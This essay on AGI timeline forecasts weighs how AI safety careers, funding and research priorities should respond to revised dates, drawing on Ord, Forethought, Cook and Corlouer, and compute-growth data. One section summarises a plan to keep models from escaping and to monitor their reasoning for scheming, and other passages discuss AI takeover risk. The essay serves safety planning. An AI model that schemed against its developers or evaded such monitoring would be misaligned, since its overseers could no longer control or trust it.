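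There are better reasons for caution. The same post concedes that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from something like current methods, and that academics find it harder than company researchers to work on the most advanced models. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says a doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and recommends direct work to people who mainly want skills or credibility. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* replies that students can leave if timelines shorten, though doing so may upset their supervisor. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the usual alternatives are much worse at training people to lead research, but accepts that a PhD isn't the best preparation for most jobs in the field.

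This advice is based on experience and anecdote rather than measurements of how much a doctorate improves later work. Still, it suggests that the decision to do one should usually depend on the supervisor, the topic and the job the student wants afterwards. A shift of a few years in the forecast should be decisive only for someone who was close to undecided.

Two people with the same forecast may also be right to make different choices. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026) discusses scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says that not everyone has to bet on the earliest. For example, a new graduate has little influence now but could have a lot by 2035, when a senior government official who is influential today may have retired.

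### Starting too late

Putting off slow work until it is clear that AGI isn't coming soon makes that work less likely to finish before AGI. With the median forecast for AGI six years away, a four-year project that starts today has a 63% chance of finishing first, while one that starts in two years has a 50% chance. MacAskill and Taylor likewise warn that not all work aimed at later dates can be put off without loss.

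With the shorter forecasts of 2026, funders face the opposite problem of what to do with slow projects that have already begun. A four-year project that started at the end of 2025 has three years left at the end of 2026. If the median forecast for AGI is again two years away, the project has a 35% chance of finishing in time, compared with 25% for a new four-year project. Finishing it also costs less than funding a new one, because part of the money has already been spent. A funder can therefore reasonably keep paying for a project that is under way while refusing to start a similar one.

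Some work is useful whether AGI arrives early or late, which reduces the need to choose between preparing for one or the other. The Forethought note observes that work aimed at an early arrival builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AGI takes longer. A commenter on the forum version of Ord's Forethought essay goes further and says that work for short timelines usually carries over well to long ones, but that work for long timelines carries over less well to short ones in practice.

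How well today's work carries over to a later AGI date depends on the project. Someone who learns to find dangerous behaviour in today's models will probably be good at finding it in later models, even if the tests themselves become obsolete. Shares in today's leading AI company or a close relationship with one president's advisers may be worth very little by 2033. Ord advises people who take later dates seriously to be less keen on approaches tailored to the present. He points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years ago.

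## The case for still preparing first for an early arrival

A person whose median estimate for AGI's arrival has moved to the early 2030s still gives it some chance of arriving much sooner. If the chance of arrival is the same each year until AGI arrives, as in the worked example, a median six years away implies a 21% chance of arrival within two years. Some people in AI safety would put most of their effort into preparing for an arrival that early, because they think the same work does far more good if AGI comes early.

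Leverage is how much good a given effort does if AGI arrives at a given time. The value of preparing for that time is the probability that AGI arrives then, multiplied by the leverage. In the example, AGI is nearly four times as likely to arrive after the next two years as during them, so work that helps only in the early case needs nearly four times the leverage of work that helps only in the later case to be the better choice. If the median were two years away, the two cases would be equally likely, and any advantage in leverage would be enough.

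### Neglectedness

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, suggested that AI safety might be more neglected if AGI came soon, so each person's work would count for more. Delaney includes this in a list of considerations for and against acting on short timelines. If AGI arrives early, few people will have had the chance to work on safety, and most of the world isn't yet taking an early intelligence explosion seriously.

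The size of this effect depends on how much past research still counts. Suppose the field grows by 20% a year, and doubling the total amount of work halves the value of one more person's contribution. Counting only work from now on, the field would do 2.2 times this year's work over two years and 9.9 times over six, so a contribution would be worth 4.5 times as much if AGI arrived in two years rather than six. But past research is still useful, and if the field has always grown at 20%, it adds up to five times this year's work. Including it lowers the ratio to about two.

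If most people in AI safety prepare for AGI in 2027, preparation for 2035 may become the more neglected work. One reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum copy of the Forethought note, had the impression that this had already happened, perhaps through social bias. Delaney suggested analysing how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline, which would help settle the question.

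### Predictability

People who expect AGI soon can name the companies likely to build it, the methods those companies will probably use and the politicians who will be in office. Some already work at those companies. Someone answering the LessWrong copy of Kokotajlo's question, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, pointed out that these companies seem at least somewhat concerned about safety, whereas a less sympathetic company or a national government might build AGI later. MacAskill and Taylor also expect the AI safety community to lose influence over time, because officials running a government project would be harder to reach than today's company leaders.

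Familiarity with today's leading companies and methods is a strong reason to prioritize preparing for AGI in 2027 over 2045, but a weaker reason to prioritize 2027 over 2031. Many of the same companies will probably still be leading in 2031, and people will be able to learn about new methods as they appear. Familiarity also helps only if the companies will act on advice.

*Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, quantifies neglectedness and predictability together. It relies on forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who gives roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. The post then uses the dates of the most important decisions about AI instead of the arrival date, since people will make some of these decisions before AGI and some after it. Greenblatt endorsed placing about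 15% of these decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

The author guesses that, compared with 2029–2036, work has three times as much leverage before 2029 and a third as much after 2036. Multiplying each period's importance by its leverage and rescaling the results to total 100% raises the share for the period before 2029 from 15% to 44%.

The post's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that makes the graduate 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Before the adjustment for leverage, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work immediately, 63 to 60, because the student misses the 15% of importance that comes before 2029 but gets 1.4 times the following 45%. After the adjustment, the degree scores lower, about 61 to 87. On these figures, the degree's advantage would disappear even if work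 before 2029 had only 1.2 times as much leverage as later work.

The multipliers are very rough: they come from a 2024 survey within Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and the author says they may be totally wrong. Lowering the multiplier of three to 1.5 would reduce the share before 2029 from 44% to 28%. Even with the original figures, the author doesn't call for a large change, because the AI safety field may already divide its effort in roughly these proportions.

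### Work that can wait

Delaney also considers option value. Someone who prepares for AGI in 2027 and finds that it hasn't come can start preparing for a later date, but someone who prepares for 2035 can't go back and prepare earlier if AGI arrives in 2027.

Suppose 100 people think AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in eight. If they all prepare for the early date first, they put 200 person-years into it. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, they have 600 person-years left to prepare for the later date. The later date gets three times as much work even though nobody worked on it at first, so thinking the dates are equally likely is no reason to split today's effort equally.

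Delaney concedes that this fails for slow projects such as building a community, which people can't rush at the end. It also assumes that people will eventually switch to the later work. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, someone who has waited two years still faces a 21% chance of arrival in the next two. They have the same reason as before to put off the later work, and could keep doing so until AGI arrives. A funder can avoid this by setting aside a fixed share of its budget for slow work now.

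Preparing for AGI to arrive early can also do harm if it arrives late. For example, a researcher might join a leading AI company to be there when it builds AGI, and in doing so help it build AGI sooner.

### Where the danger is, and where success is possible

Early arrival may account for a disproportionate share of the risk. If someone sees a 21% chance that AGI arrives within two years, and thinks AI takeover is 50% likely in that case but only 5% likely if AGI arrives later, then nearly three quarters of the total takeover risk comes from the early case. Delaney calls working on this case firefighting, and gives an example in which half of the catastrophes a person expects come from the earliest fifth of their forecast. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on optimistic worlds and that it was reasonable to focus on desperate ones "because that's where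 a lot of the risk lives".

But a large danger may be impossible to reduce. People who expect failure if AGI arrives early sometimes conclude that work should focus on a late arrival instead. If humanity survives only when AGI comes late, only work for that case can succeed. Delaney calls this reasoning "playing to your outs", after a losing card player who plays for the few cards that could still win.

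Both conclusions can follow from the same assumption about how effort helps. Suppose a project doubles the odds of avoiding takeover, whatever the starting odds.

| | Early arrival | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Less worried person: chance of avoiding takeover | 50%, rising to 67% | 95%, rising to 97% |
| Pessimist: chance of avoiding takeover | 5%, rising to 10% | 50%, rising to 67% |

*An illustration with invented figures: the effect of a project that doubles the odds of success.*

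The project helps most where success and failure are about equally likely, which is the early case for the less worried person and the later case for the pessimist. After multiplying by the chance of each arrival (21% and 79%), the less worried person gains 3.4 percentage points by preparing for the early case and 1.9 by preparing for the later one. The pessimist gains 0.9 points from preparing for the early case and 13 from preparing for the later one. The pessimist's choice depends on a later arrival improving the chances of success, as Harms of MIRI believes it does. Someone who thinks failure is 95% likely whenever AGI arrives has no such reason to favor the later case.

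### Forethought's estimates

These arguments all leave out how good the future would be if humanity avoided takeover. MacAskill and Taylor try to include this in the Forethought note, but they call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

They describe three scenarios. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI. Improvements in software will probably drive a rapid intelligence explosion, and there will be no binding international agreement about it. If automation comes by the end of 2035, AI at today's level or higher will have had a decade to spread through the economy. Another company, a government project or China may have taken the lead by then. In the 2045 scenario, they think China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. The safety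 community will have had 20 more years to improve its strategy, but may have fewer good ways to spend its money.

The note separates two ways of doing good. Let *S* be the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and *F* the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Then

$$\text{takeover impact} = \Delta S \times F, \qquad \text{trajectory impact} = S \times \Delta F$$

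where Δ*S* and Δ*F* are the improvements that a person's work makes. Preventing takeover does more good when the future it saves is a good one. Improving that future, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI, does more good when humanity is likely to avoid takeover.

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that *F* is 30–50% higher if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% higher than if it comes in 2045. At the top of the 2027 comparison, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world. This treats the two dates as equally likely. With *p* for the probability of each date, preparing for 2027 is better only if

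$$\frac{\Delta S_{2027}}{\Delta S_{2035}} > \frac{p_{2035}}{p_{2027}} \times \frac{F_{2035}}{F_{2027}}$$

If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the bar rises to 2 × 1.5 = 3 points. A researcher who could reduce the risk by two points in the 2027 world or by one point in the 2035 world should prepare for 2027 if the dates are equally likely, but for 2035 if 2035 is twice as likely.

The estimates of *F* come from multiplying four probabilities, which the two authors guessed separately.

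| Chance of each condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or of bargaining between groups | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
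| *F*, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

*Forethought's inputs, with Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second. Each probability assumes no AI takeover and that the conditions in the rows above hold.*

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. A failure of reflection might mean that a society fixes its values before it has had time to reconsider them.

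Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection. If the chances in those two rows were the same for both dates, the advantage would shrink from about 30% to 4% on Taylor's figures and from about 55% to 6% on MacAskill's. These rows are also among the least certain. Taylor calls her numbers in both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. The direct risk of power concentration changes less, because the greater influence of authoritarian states partly offsets the fall in Taylor's estimate of the risk of a coup in the United States, from 22% to 10% by 2035. Concentration of power also affects the values row, since a smaller ruling group is less likely to include anyone with good values.

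Taylor's four inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note. Correcting this error reduces her estimate of 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to about 75%, but doesn't change the order of the three dates.

The authors had expected later dates to look better, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. After doing the exercise they were much less sure, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same guesses made on another day, could easily put 2027 first. Their main point is that the value of the future needs to be counted at all, and someone who accepts that can reasonably ignore the exact percentages.

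They think efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. They advise experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately to prepare for the short end of that range, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if only a couple of years are left. They advise funders to prepare for dates closer to 2035, when more organisations will be able to use large grants and money may also buy the labour of human-level AI researchers during a slower takeoff.

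For work that improves the future without reducing takeover risk, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for AGI to arrive more than ten years from now, because they expect humanity to be more likely to avoid takeover in that case. Their one serious reason for doubt is that today's AI models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to train to respect human values, and later systems might work differently.

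None of Forethought's three dates falls in the early 2030s. If *F*, its estimate of the future's value, rose steadily between 2027 and 2035, it would be 15–25% higher in 2031 than in 2027, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. For someone choosing whether to prepare for AGI in 2027 or 2031, the probability of each date and the chance of reducing takeover risk matter much more than *F*.

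### A plan for 2027

Preparing first for an early arrival requires a plan that could work in the time available. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, complained that he could find no detailed public plan of this kind. He imagined a company announcing that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice if doing so caused a delay of no more than three months. At the time, his median estimate for when an AI could replace a top researcher was 2027, but he thought people with later medians should also have a plan if they gave that scenario at least a 10% chance.

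In planning for AGI within two or three years, Hobbhahn assumed that there would be no scientific breakthrough in alignment, no major treaty and no fundamental change in how companies build AI. Google DeepMind also assumes in its safety approach that current methods will continue, but it treats the timeline as uncertain, as its researcher Samuel Albanie discussed in AXRP's episode *45* (2025). A technical plan can therefore rely on today's methods without assuming that AGI will arrive in 2027.

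Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. The company must protect its model, including from theft by outsiders and escape by the model. It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, isn't successfully scheming, or secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. If it meets both goals, the company could use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in under a year, before building anything more powerful.

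Most of the essential work in Hobbhahn's plan uses existing techniques. He wanted companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use. He wanted them to monitor that reasoning and the models' actions, and to build controls that still work if the reasoning is misleading. He also wanted researchers to check 100 million real responses for signs of scheming. He compared the whole plan to fitting a car with brakes before thinking about airbags.

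Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which appeared later that month, is a similar playbook for an AI developer, with rules for dividing limited resources between goals as circumstances change. Both plans rely heavily on the company that builds AGI. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that his assumptions left out governments, and suggested a different plan for the same date that would include demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to officials, preparing for emergencies, and agreeing on a response if one company gets far ahead of the others. People preparing for 2027 could therefore spend their time very differently, depending on whether they expect the American government to act.

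Much of Hobbhahn's plan would still help if AGI came in 2032. Better security and monitoring are useful in the meantime, and some of the strongest security measures would take longer than two or three years anyway. The plan's main drawback is that it gives fundamental alignment research lower priority. Hobbhahn wanted that research to continue, but thought it was too risky to rely on it succeeding within two or three years. He even wondered whether researchers should stop doing most experiments themselves and write 100 project proposals for future AI systems to carry out. That might make sense with two years left, but if AGI took seven, researchers would have missed several years of learning from their own experiments.

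## The case for planning across the whole range of dates

Preparing mainly for an early arrival and shifting towards slower work both depend on a view about when AGI will come. Toby Ord thinks nobody knows enough to predict the date precisely. In *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and should choose plans that suit the whole range of credible dates. On this view, people who planned only for 2027 in early 2025 were wrong to rely on a single year, and those who simply changed the year to 2031 repeated the mistake.

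Ord gives two reasons for forecasting a wide range of dates. The first is that informed people from several fields still disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that they see the matter more clearly than nearly everyone else. The second is that even the forecasters best known for a particular date give wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AGI, but gave only a 27% chance of its arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood those numbers would say that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. He admits that this summary understates how informative the forecast is, but prefers it to "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

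Ord's own forecast is wider still, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range of three to 100 years. In July 2026, after several forecasters had moved to earlier dates, he told Wiblin (2026) that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

Disagreement justifies a wide range of dates only if the people who disagree are about equally likely to be right. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated recent progress, which is a reason to give the longest forecasts less weight. One reader of the Forethought essay on LessWrong wanted Ord to narrow his estimate at least as far as Lifland's. But Lifland's median for AGI was then 2035, only three years before Ord's, so this would remove some of the latest dates and keep most of the range.

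### Testing a plan against a spread

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast in June 2026 that is easy to plan with. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gets the early dates by extending present trends, and he thinks AI that improves AI could bring AGI even sooner. His reasons for later dates include a shortage of compute from about 2028, a lack of training data at the top of the human range, and the possibility that he is wrong about everything.

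Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2034. The end of 2030 is three sevenths of the way between those dates, so a straight line between his estimates gives AGI about a 36% chance of arriving by then. A project that finishes at the end of 2030 therefore has about a 64% chance of being in time. If Alexander moved all his dates three years later, that chance would rise to 75%.

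| Project finishes at the end of | In time on Alexander's dates | In time if all his dates move three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 64% | 75% |
| 2034 | 50% | 61% |
| 2040 | 36% | 43% |
| 2045 | 25% | 32% |

*Straight-line interpolation between Alexander's figures.*

The later dates make each project 17% to 27% more likely to finish in time, which is less than most funders' uncertainty about how much good a project would do. The chances are also fairly similar across forecasters. A project ending in 2030 has roughly even odds of finishing in time under Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, 64% under Alexander's, and about 80% under Ord's. The highest of these chances is only 1.6 times the lowest, although the forecasters' medians span eight years and their definitions differ.

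A funder's choice of deadline can matter more than a revision of the forecast. Alexander also forecasts a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that it comes within three years of AGI and a 50% chance that it comes within ten. If the length of this gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, interpolation gives about an 8% chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2030. A project that finishes then and is still useful after AGI arrives would have about a 92% chance of being in time, compared with 64% if AGI's arrival were the deadline. The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because a very early AGI may come with a shorter gap, and Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt any plan that hasn't produced results by the time it arrives.

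Ord recommends hedging somewhat towards early dates, by preparing for them more than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early arrival. He also expects some ministers to misuse a wide forecast by picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only the bluntest responses will be left.

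He bases his advice to individuals on how different the world could be by 2035, when unemployment might be in double digits and the public might accept very different regulation. He suggests that people stay open to approaches that would fail today, be slower to compromise their values to please those now in charge, and spend less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

### Which work to do first

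Ord worked on a more general version of this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which asks which kinds of work to do early and which to leave until the danger is closer. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less anyone can tell about its form, so early research may address the wrong problem, or one that other people would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Against this he set four reasons for starting early:

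- Course setting: if a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more wasted work.
- Self-improvement: people and organisations use a new skill or a better reputation for longer if they gain it sooner.
- Growth: early recruits bring in more recruits, and invested money earns returns.
- Serial depth: some work has stages that must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra people can't shorten it much.

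Ord was least sure about the last, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He concluded that the best career advice might change over the decades, from building the movement to gathering flexible resources, such as money and influence, and then to doing specialist technical work.

In 2014 Ord was relying on surveys that put roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. A three-year revision hardly mattered when the wait was 25 to 35 years, but it matters more now. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building might lead to a hundred hours of work later. If a movement grows by 20% a year, that hundredfold increase takes 25 years, and after five years one hour has become only two and a half. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem when the likely companies and methods are already visible. The theory therefore favours much more direct work today than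 it did in 2014, even for someone with Ord's median of 2038.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument that an early arrival is the more neglected case into a formula. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth less the more hours other people will put in. For an early and a late arrival, the values of an extra unit of work compare as

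$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}} = \frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, with the early case covering the next 20 years and the later case the 50 years after that. Their median answers for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. This made work on the early case about three times as valuable, even though they thought that case much less likely. In a second version of the model, where work done now attracts more work in future, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual estimates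 varied enough to reverse the conclusion, so the figures mainly show that neither case should be ignored.

His "soon" covers both 2027 and 2031, so these estimates can't help anyone choose between them. His assumption about effort is more useful. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, and each piece of work helps with only one case, a field does best by dividing its effort in proportion to each case's probability. When Alexander's dates move three years later, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 36% to 25%. Under this rule, a field of 1,000 people should move about 110 of them from early-arrival to later-arrival work. This shows why a moderate change in the forecast calls for a moderate change in the plan, although the rule ignores differences in leverage and the people who will join later.

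### How fast to spend

Donors face a similar problem with money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and decides how much to spend each year. The funder can buy research, or influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Unspent money grows:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - x_R - x_I$$

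where *M* is the fund, *r* its growth rate, and *x*<sub>R</sub> and *x*<sub>I</sub> the yearly spending on research and influence. Spending faster has diminishing returns. In the model, doubling a year's research budget raises that year's growth in research by only 23%, which is a reason to spread spending over many years.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and preparedness determines *Q*, the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given time. The relationship is S-shaped, so extra preparation does little when the world is hopelessly unready or already safe, and most in between. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximises

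$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

where *p*(*t*) is the forecast for AGI's arrival and *d* is a discount rate, set at 2% a year, for other disasters that would make the work useless.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

*Approximate share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, on average, from Cook and Corlouer. The text of their post gives slightly different figures in places.*

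The best spending rate falls steeply when the median date for AGI moves from 2030 to 2040, and much less when it moves from 2040 to 2050. The date affects the rate most when the problem is hard. A funder who expects AGI soon and thinks success is difficult should spend quickly, because the money has little time to grow. One who expects AGI in 2050 should save until the fund is large enough to make a difference, then spend.

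All these rates were above the 1–3% a year that Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending, so their advice to spend more held for every date they tried. However, that advice depends heavily on their model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model leaves out research that other people pay for, which the pair consider its biggest weakness, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI. It also assumes that money grows smoothly, but their estimate of available wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

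Despite the size of these changes in the spending rate, a better forecast may add little to a funder's chance of success unless it changes the funder's beliefs substantially. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tested this with a funder unsure whether to believe a forecast with a median of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. When the funder went from near certainty in one to near certainty in the other and changed the spending schedule to match, the chance of success rose by roughly 20–40%. When the funder's confidence in either forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, the gain was close to zero.

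Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier forecast also gained very little. By interpolation, that shift brings the funder's combined median forward from about 2031 to about 2029, a change similar to many of the real revisions of 2025 and 2026. Small errors do little harm because success barely changes when spending is close to its best rate. Doubling an error generally makes the loss about four times as large. Cook's results therefore support Ord's view that being wrongly certain of a date does a planner far more harm than having a median two years off.

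### Who covers which date

Cotton-Barratt recommended a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at different dates, rather than one strategy for all of them. A field can do this even if each person in it prepares for only one date, and nobody has to think their own date is the most likely. On Alexander's figures, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. A team preparing for that will probably have prepared for the wrong date, but the chance is high enough that somebody should do the work. Cotton-Barratt recognized that it is hard to ask people to do this because they don't like looking silly, and he thought early scenarios might get too little attention as a result.

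Small organisations often can't hedge. If a policy group of five puts two people on emergency plans for next year and three on a treaty that needs a decade, it may finish neither. It would usually do better to pick a year by which it wants its part of the problem solved, and drop any work that would take longer.

Small groups have good reason to specialise, but the field is hedged only if they pick different years. In Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, AGI was most likely to arrive in the next presidential term. If every group prepared for that term, nobody would prepare for the current one, which was only somewhat less likely. Large funders can more easily prevent this because they see many groups' plans and can fund the missing work. But Ord says it is hard to know what the full portfolio of work looks like.

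People who agree that AGI could arrive across a wide range of dates can still disagree about how to divide their effort. In a reply to the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay, Greenblatt accepted Ord's main claim but still thought most people should focus on short timelines, because he sees more leverage there and expects people to think more practically about a situation close to the present. He and Ord could support the same projects but fund them in very different proportions.

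### When a new forecast should change the plan

Changing plans has its own cost. Suppose switching projects takes *c* years during which a person achieves nothing, and the new project then does a fraction *g* more good per year than the old one. The switch is worthwhile only if the new project stays the better choice for longer than

$$T = \frac{c\,(1+g)}{g}$$

years, counted from the start of the switch. Say the two projects were equally good until Alexander's dates moved three years later, and the move made one of them 17% better than the other. If switching takes six months, the new ranking has to last about three and a half years. Someone who began switching when the AI Futures Project published its longer forecasts in December 2025 would have had new reasons to switch back by April, before finishing. If the new project were twice as good as the old one, the ranking would need to last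 only a year.

Cook points out that people who expect their confidence in a forecast to fall should lower it now, so on average they should expect no change. They therefore shouldn't assume that every revision will soon reverse. The swings of 2025 and 2026 are evidence that the next revision may be large, but they don't show which way it will go. That favours choosing projects that are easy to redirect and reviewing plans when a grant, contract or degree ends, because switching is easiest then.

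Clear warning shortly before AGI would justify a much faster change. Cook and Corlouer found that funders' results improved by 36% if they could recognise that AGI was six months away and spend 10% of their money in that time. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, results improved by 56%. These gains depend on having a plan ready for spending the money, and funders can write one whatever their forecast. Ord doubts that the uncertainty will clear until events are already under way, so funders may get less warning than this, or none.

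METR's November report on Anthropic is the best test so far of what should count as a reason to change plans. Unlike most of the December 2025 revision, it brought new evidence about AI itself. After the report, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. If we take 50% as the middle of that range, a funder who had used Alexander's 25% and now trusted both forecasts equally would move to about 38%. That shifts 50 percentage points of confidence from one forecast to the other. The ten-point shifts that made almost no difference in Cook's model were far smaller, though his forecasts were further apart than these two.

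If the field divided its effort in proportion to probability, about 130 people in every 1,000 would move to preparing for AGI that arrives by the end of 2027. Because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, a funder might reasonably begin with new grants and wait for similar measurements from a second company before cancelling existing grants.

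## Whether compute growth slows around 2030, and what follows for the dates

In many of the examples so far, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. That may be wrong. AI has improved largely because companies use much more compute each year, and they probably can't keep increasing it at the present rate far into the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived when growth slows, the wait could be much longer than the few years by which forecasts moved in 2025.

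### Where the growth came from

The compute used to train the largest models has grown more than fourfold a year. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2026) attributes this to higher spending (2.5-fold a year), faster chips (1.3-fold), and chips better suited to AI work (another 1.3-fold). Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for nearly two thirds of the growth.

Much of that money bought resources that had been going to other uses. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced production capacity to mobile phones. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. Their share can double once more, but after that AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC adds factories. AI companies have also drawn researchers from elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March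 2025.

The share of compute that goes into a single training run can't rise forever. *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, found that the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity. It projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, while total capacity grew 2.3-fold a year. At those rates, the largest run's share would nearly double every year and reach 100% around 2031. In practice, companies would have to stop raising the share earlier, because they compete for chips and need many of them to serve customers.

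As of late 2026, the slowdown is still mostly a forecast:

- The world's AI chips equalled more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The total had tripled during 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- The amount of new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant.
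- The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI reported in June.
- Shipments of Google's AI chips by its supplier Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.
- American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

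### Money, machines and building time

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that money will be the main limit on the growth of the largest AI training systems. Their computing power had been growing about 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first figure was barely plausible and that companies couldn't pay the second unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems might become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, but repeating that increase at the slower rate would take another 22 years, until 2050.

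The date is sensitive to how much growth slows. A commenter on the post expected compute to grow about 1.56-fold a year, because chip factories would keep expanding and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years and end in 2045.

Nesov also expected companies to run short of new text to train on, and doubted that reinforcement learning on checkable problems would create general abilities. The shortage of text has become less pressing, since models can now generate correct solutions for their successors to learn from. The doubt about reinforcement learning has been only partly answered. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but mathematics is where this kind of training should work best.

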